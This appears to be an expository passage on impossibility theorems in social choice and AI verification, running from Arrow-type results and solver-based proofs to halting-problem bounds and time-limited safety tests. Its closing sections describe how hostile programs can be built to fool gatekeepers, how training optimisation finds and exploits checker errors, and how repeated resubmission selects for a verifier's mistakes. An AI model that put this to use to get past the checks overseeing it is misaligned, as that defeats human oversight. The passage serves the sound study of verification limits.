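Geist and Endriss (2011), in *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*, turned the method into a systematic search. They studied how an agent that can rank single outcomes should rank sets of outcomes, for example when it knows only that an action will lead to one of several. Kannai and Peleg had proved in 1984 that when there are six or more outcomes, no complete ranking of sets meets two conditions that seem obvious. The first is that adding an outcome better than everything in a set improves the set, and adding one worse than everything in it makes the set worse. The second is that if one set is better than another, adding the same new outcome to both does not reverse their order.

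Geist and Endriss took 20 conditions from the literature and tested all of their roughly one million combinations for up to eight outcomes. They first proved that, for conditions with a certain logical form, an impossibility for one number of outcomes carries over to every larger number. In about a day, the search found 312,432 inconsistent combinations, which reduce to 84 minimal theorems. One of these theorems rules out a set of conditions that a paper published in 2000 had claimed were compatible.

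The results also show which conditions the theorems depend on. Kannai and Peleg's theorem needs completeness, which requires the agent to compare every pair of sets. Without it, the other conditions are compatible for up to eight outcomes. Two of the 20 conditions appear in none of the 84 theorems. The search would miss a conflict that needs more than eight outcomes or a condition outside those 20.

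### Which cases a proof needs

A solver can also find a small group of cases that is enough to prove an impossibility. Geist and Peters (2017), in *Computer-aided Methods for Social Choice Theory*, give an example with three voters and three options. It assumes that an option ranked first by a majority must win and that no voter can gain by misreporting their preferences. The full encoding has 12,048 statements about 216 preference profiles. From these, a program extracted nine statements about five profiles that cannot all be true, though any eight of the nine can be.

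One of the five is the cyclic profile (ABC, BCA and CAB). Starting from it gives an even shorter proof, because some voter gains by lying whoever wins. If A wins, voter 2 can pretend to rank C first, and C then wins with a majority, which voter 2 prefers. Similarly, if B wins, voter 3 can pretend to rank A first, and if C wins, voter 1 can pretend to rank B first. This proof needs seven statements about four profiles, so a minimal list isn't always the smallest one. It also works if voters may hold only the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, so a domain restriction that allows all three doesn't remove the impossibility.

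Researchers can sometimes use solvers to find the smallest case in which an impossibility holds. Hervé Moulin studied voting rules that always elect an option if it beats every other one in a head-to-head majority vote. He proved in 1988 that with four options and 25 voters, every such rule sometimes leaves a voter worse off than if they had abstained. Geist and Peters report that researchers later used solvers to prove the same result for 12 voters and to find a rule that avoids the problem for up to 11.

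### Which alignment theorems are minimal

To show that an alignment theorem is minimal, one needs an example for each condition dropped. Known examples settle the question for several theorems:

| Theorem | Are its conditions minimal? |
|---|---|
| Agarwal: no verifier is sound, complete and fast | Yes. Any two of the three are achievable together. |
| Panigrahy and Sharan: no AI is accurate, trusted and human-level | Yes, if one sound theory contains every proof that humans can give |
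| Containment: no gatekeeper approves every safe program, approves no unsafe one and always stops | No. As Pérez-Acle proves, the first two conditions already conflict. |

For neural networks, Agarwal's theorem also assumes that P ≠ NP. Designers can't relax this assumption, because its truth doesn't depend on what they do.

Thornley's theorem that useful agents care when they shut down is small enough to check by hand. Consider three outcomes: one fact discovered before an early shutdown, two facts before an early shutdown, and one fact before a late shutdown. These four conditions conflict:

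- The agent prefers two facts to one when the timing is the same.
- It has no preference between outcomes with different shutdown times.
- Its preferences satisfy Completeness.
- Its preferences satisfy Transitivity.

Completeness requires the late outcome to be exactly as good as each early one. Transitivity then makes the two early outcomes equally good, which contradicts the first condition. Dropping any one of the four conditions makes the other three compatible. The conflict remains if we add more outcomes, because these three are still among them. The encoding also implicitly assumes Thornley's Option Set Independence, because it uses one ranking for every choice.

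### What a finite encoding needs

Claims based on the halting problem don't reduce to a finite case in this way. For any finite list of programs, some table contains all the correct verdicts, so a solver would find at every size that a correct verifier exists. The impossibility appears only when one verifier has to handle infinitely many programs. NP-hardness results don't reduce to a finite case either, because they concern how running time grows as problems get larger. A computer can still check a human's proof of either kind of result step by step.

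Theorems about preferences, votes or finite sets of policies are better candidates. The encoding needs a finite list of cases, conditions that refer only to those cases, and a proof that a conflict among the conditions persists in larger problems. The proof can fail, for example if an impossibility holds only for odd numbers of voters.

Probabilities make the search space infinite, but some solvers can handle real numbers. Florian Brandl, Felix Brandt and Christian Geist used one to prove that, with at least four voters and four options, no randomized voting rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike is both efficient and safe from strategic voting, in a certain sense. Their solver worked with linear inequalities. The standard loss function for reward models isn't linear, so proving theorems about those models this way would need a different solver or a simpler loss function.

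### How often majorities cycle

Even if a theorem needs all of its conditions, the cases that break a rule may be rare. For majority voting, how often cycles occur depends heavily on how preferences are spread among voters. The table gives the chance of a cycle among three options if each voter independently draws a ranking at random.

| Distribution of rankings | Three voters | Very many voters |
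|---|---|---|
| The four single-peaked rankings on the line A–B–C, equally likely | 0% | 0% |
| All six strict rankings, equally likely | 5.6% | 8.8% |
| ABC with probability 25%, each of the other five with 15% | 5.4% | Almost 0% |
| ABC, BCA and CAB, equally likely | 22.2% | Almost 100% |

The 8.8% in the second row depends on a perfect balance between the rankings. In the third row, 55% of voters are expected to prefer A to B, B to C and A to C. In a large electorate, those majorities almost always appear, so there is no cycle. *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (Sana, Wells and colleagues, 2025) says that uniform distributions are widely recognised as highly unrealistic.

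### Quantitative versions of Arrow's theorem

Another rule that satisfies independence might almost never produce a cycle. Arrow's theorem guarantees only that each rule has at least one bad profile. With 100 voters and all six rankings equally likely, any single profile has a probability of about 10^−78, which is too small to worry about.

*A Quantitative Arrow Theorem* (Mossel, 2009) proved that the bad cases are not always so rare. The distance between two rules is the probability that they disagree on a random profile. For a fixed number of options and any distance ε > 0, there is a probability δ > 0 such that, for any number of voters, every independent rule more than ε away from all independent rules that never fail has at least a δ chance of failing to produce a ranking (∀ε ∃δ ∀ number of voters ∀ rule). Because δ is chosen before the number of voters, adding voters can't bring that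 chance below δ. With three options, the independent rules that never fail either follow or reverse one voter's ranking, or always put some option first or last.

Gil Kalai proved a version in 2002 for three options and rules that give each option an even chance against every other. Mossel's theorem covers all independent rules, but its δ is exp(−C/ε^21) for some constant C. If C were 1, a distance of 0.1 would give e^(−10^21), which is far too small to be useful. In *A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (2010), Nathan Keller improved this bound to a constant times ε³ and showed that the power of three is essentially the best possible. His constant is also extremely small, so the theorem is a poor guide to actual frequencies.

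In a more informative result described by Mossel, majority voting has the lowest chance of a cycle in large electorates among rules that treat options evenly and give no voter much influence. The 8.8% is therefore about the lowest chance such a rule can achieve when all rankings are equally likely. Mossel's theorem also holds for some distributions where rankings aren't equally likely, but every ranking must be possible and as likely as its reverse. It doesn't cover single-peaked preferences, where majority voting is still a way out.

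### Measuring failures in real elections

Sana and colleagues measure how badly a rule breaks a condition on a particular set of votes. For independence, they remove each candidate in turn, rerun the rule and count how many pairs of the remaining candidates change order. The score is 1 if nothing changes and 0 if every removal reverses the whole ranking of the remaining candidates. For unanimity, they find the pair of candidates whose order in the result has the fewest voters agreeing with it, and call that share of voters s. The score is s/(1 − s) if s is below one half, and 1 otherwise.

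For example, Maura-Rivero and colleagues simulate five people, two of whom rank the colours red, green, blue and three of whom rank them blue, red, green. Borda's rule puts red first, blue second and green third. Removing green puts blue above red, but removing red or blue doesn't change the order of the other two, so the independence score is 2/3. Only 40% of people rank red above blue, so the unanimity score is 0.4/0.6, which is also 2/3. The result reverses no unanimous preference, so the unanimity score measures how closely the result follows majorities.

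Sana and colleagues applied the scores to 1,070 Scottish local elections and compared five voting rules. In one Renfrewshire ward in 2022, Borda's rule scored 0.93 for independence and 1 for unanimity. The single transferable vote, which eliminates candidates in rounds, scored 0.73 and 0.44. Across all the elections, Borda's rule most often had the highest scores. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single transferable vote, because Scotland uses it to fill several seats rather than to rank candidates.

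The paper also has a "Quantitative Arrow's Theorem", under which a rule is a dictatorship exactly when its independence score is always 1 and its unanimity score is always above 0. This restates Arrow's theorem in terms of the scores but, unlike Mossel's theorem, gives no lower bound on how often other rules fail.

### A procedure for almost all programs

The halting problem has an average-case result too. *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2006) proved that a fast procedure can solve it for almost all programs in one common model of computation. In this model, a head changes its internal state as it moves left and right along a tape that has a left end but no right end. If the head falls off the left end, the computation breaks down.

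The procedure runs a program with n states for n steps. It gives an answer if the program halts or the head falls off the tape before any state repeats; otherwise it gives no answer. As n grows, the share of programs it can answer approaches 100%. A random program with many states keeps entering new states at first, so its head is equally likely to move left or right at each step. A head that moves this way from the end of the tape eventually falls off with probability 1.

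Almost all of these programs therefore break down before they do anything interesting. The proof fails for tapes that are endless in both directions, and Hamkins and Miasnikov left that case open. They also warn that "almost all" can depend on unimportant details. For example, most random texts in a programming language such as C++ contain errors, so if every text with an error counted as a program that does nothing, almost every program would be trivial. *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) studies problems that become decidable if we ignore a negligible share of cases. But listing many trivial cases between the hard ones can make the hard share negligible without making any hard case easier.

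### Random programs and hostile ones

Pérez-Acle measured how often a simple safety test fails on random programs. He generated 200,000 programs at each of 11 lengths, from 4 to 24 instructions, for a total of 2.2 million. The test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and approved it if it had not performed a forbidden operation. About 1.6% of the programs were unsafe. Errors were most common among the longest programs:

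| Length of test | Unsafe 24-instruction programs wrongly approved |
|---|---|
| 8 steps | 30.2% |
| 16 steps | 2.9% |
| 32 steps | 0.2% |
| 128 steps or more | None |

At 64 steps, the test missed only two unsafe programs in the sample. These figures leave out programs whose true status Pérez-Acle could not establish. Those programs may be harder to classify than average, so the figures may make the test look better than it is.

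Longer tests didn't remove every kind of error. Pérez-Acle's confidentiality rule compares a program's output for two values of a secret. Tests of 64 steps or more wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the programs that obeyed this rule, depending on the programs' length, and lengthening the tests further didn't lower the rate. He found that the programs wrongly rejected by the longest tests all published the same endless sequence in both runs, but at different speeds, so one run was ahead of the other wherever the test stopped.

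He also used the construction from his proof about time limits to build a hostile program for each of eight gatekeepers. With time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps, the gatekeeper that ran the program for the full time limit was always right, and the seven faster ones were always wrong. The hostile programs were a few hundred characters long. Random sampling is very unlikely to produce one, but a computer can generate one from the gatekeeper's code.

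### When rarity is enough

AI systems are selected rather than drawn at random, so the bad case may be more or less common among them than in a random sample. Training searches for a system that scores well, so if exploiting an error raises the score, the search will tend to find that error, as the optimiser does in Cross and colleagues' railway junction example. Attackers also look for errors deliberately. Engineers can make the bad case less common by choosing designs that are easy to verify.

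Rarity still offers some protection if selection is weak. Suppose a randomly produced system is bad with probability p, and selection makes no system more than K times as likely as before. The chance of selecting a bad system is then at most K × p. If a developer trains 1,000 systems independently and keeps the one with the highest score, K is at most 1,000. If one system in a million is bad, that chance is at most one in 1,000. This calculation doesn't cover a search that improves one system step by step, because such a search may reach systems that independent draws would almost never produce.

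Testers can also supply the randomness themselves by choosing inputs at random after they receive a system. If it passes enough of these tests without a failure, they can be highly confident that it rarely fails on such inputs. This holds even if the builder is hostile, as long as the system behaves the same way in tests and in use. It doesn't protect against inputs that an attacker chooses later.

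Whether rarity survives a fully hostile choice of cases depends on what the method does when it can't find the answer:

| Who chooses the cases | A method that is never wrong but abstains on a share p of random cases | A method that is wrong on a share p of random cases |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Abstains with probability p | Errs with probability p |
| Selection by a factor of at most K | Abstains with probability at most K × p | Errs with probability at most K × p |
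| An adversary who knows the method | May always abstain, but never errs | May always err |

Hamkins and Miasnikov's procedure is never wrong, because it answers only after the program halts or the head falls off the tape. Pérez-Acle's time-limited test approves any program that has behaved well up to the time limit, so it can approve one that misbehaves later.

A builder can safely redesign a rejected system and resubmit it until it is approved if the approval method is never wrong. But a method that is only usually right may eventually approve an unsafe version, because repeated submission selects for its mistakes. For example, if each unsafe version independently has a 1% chance of approval, the chance that at least one of 100 versions is approved is about 63%.
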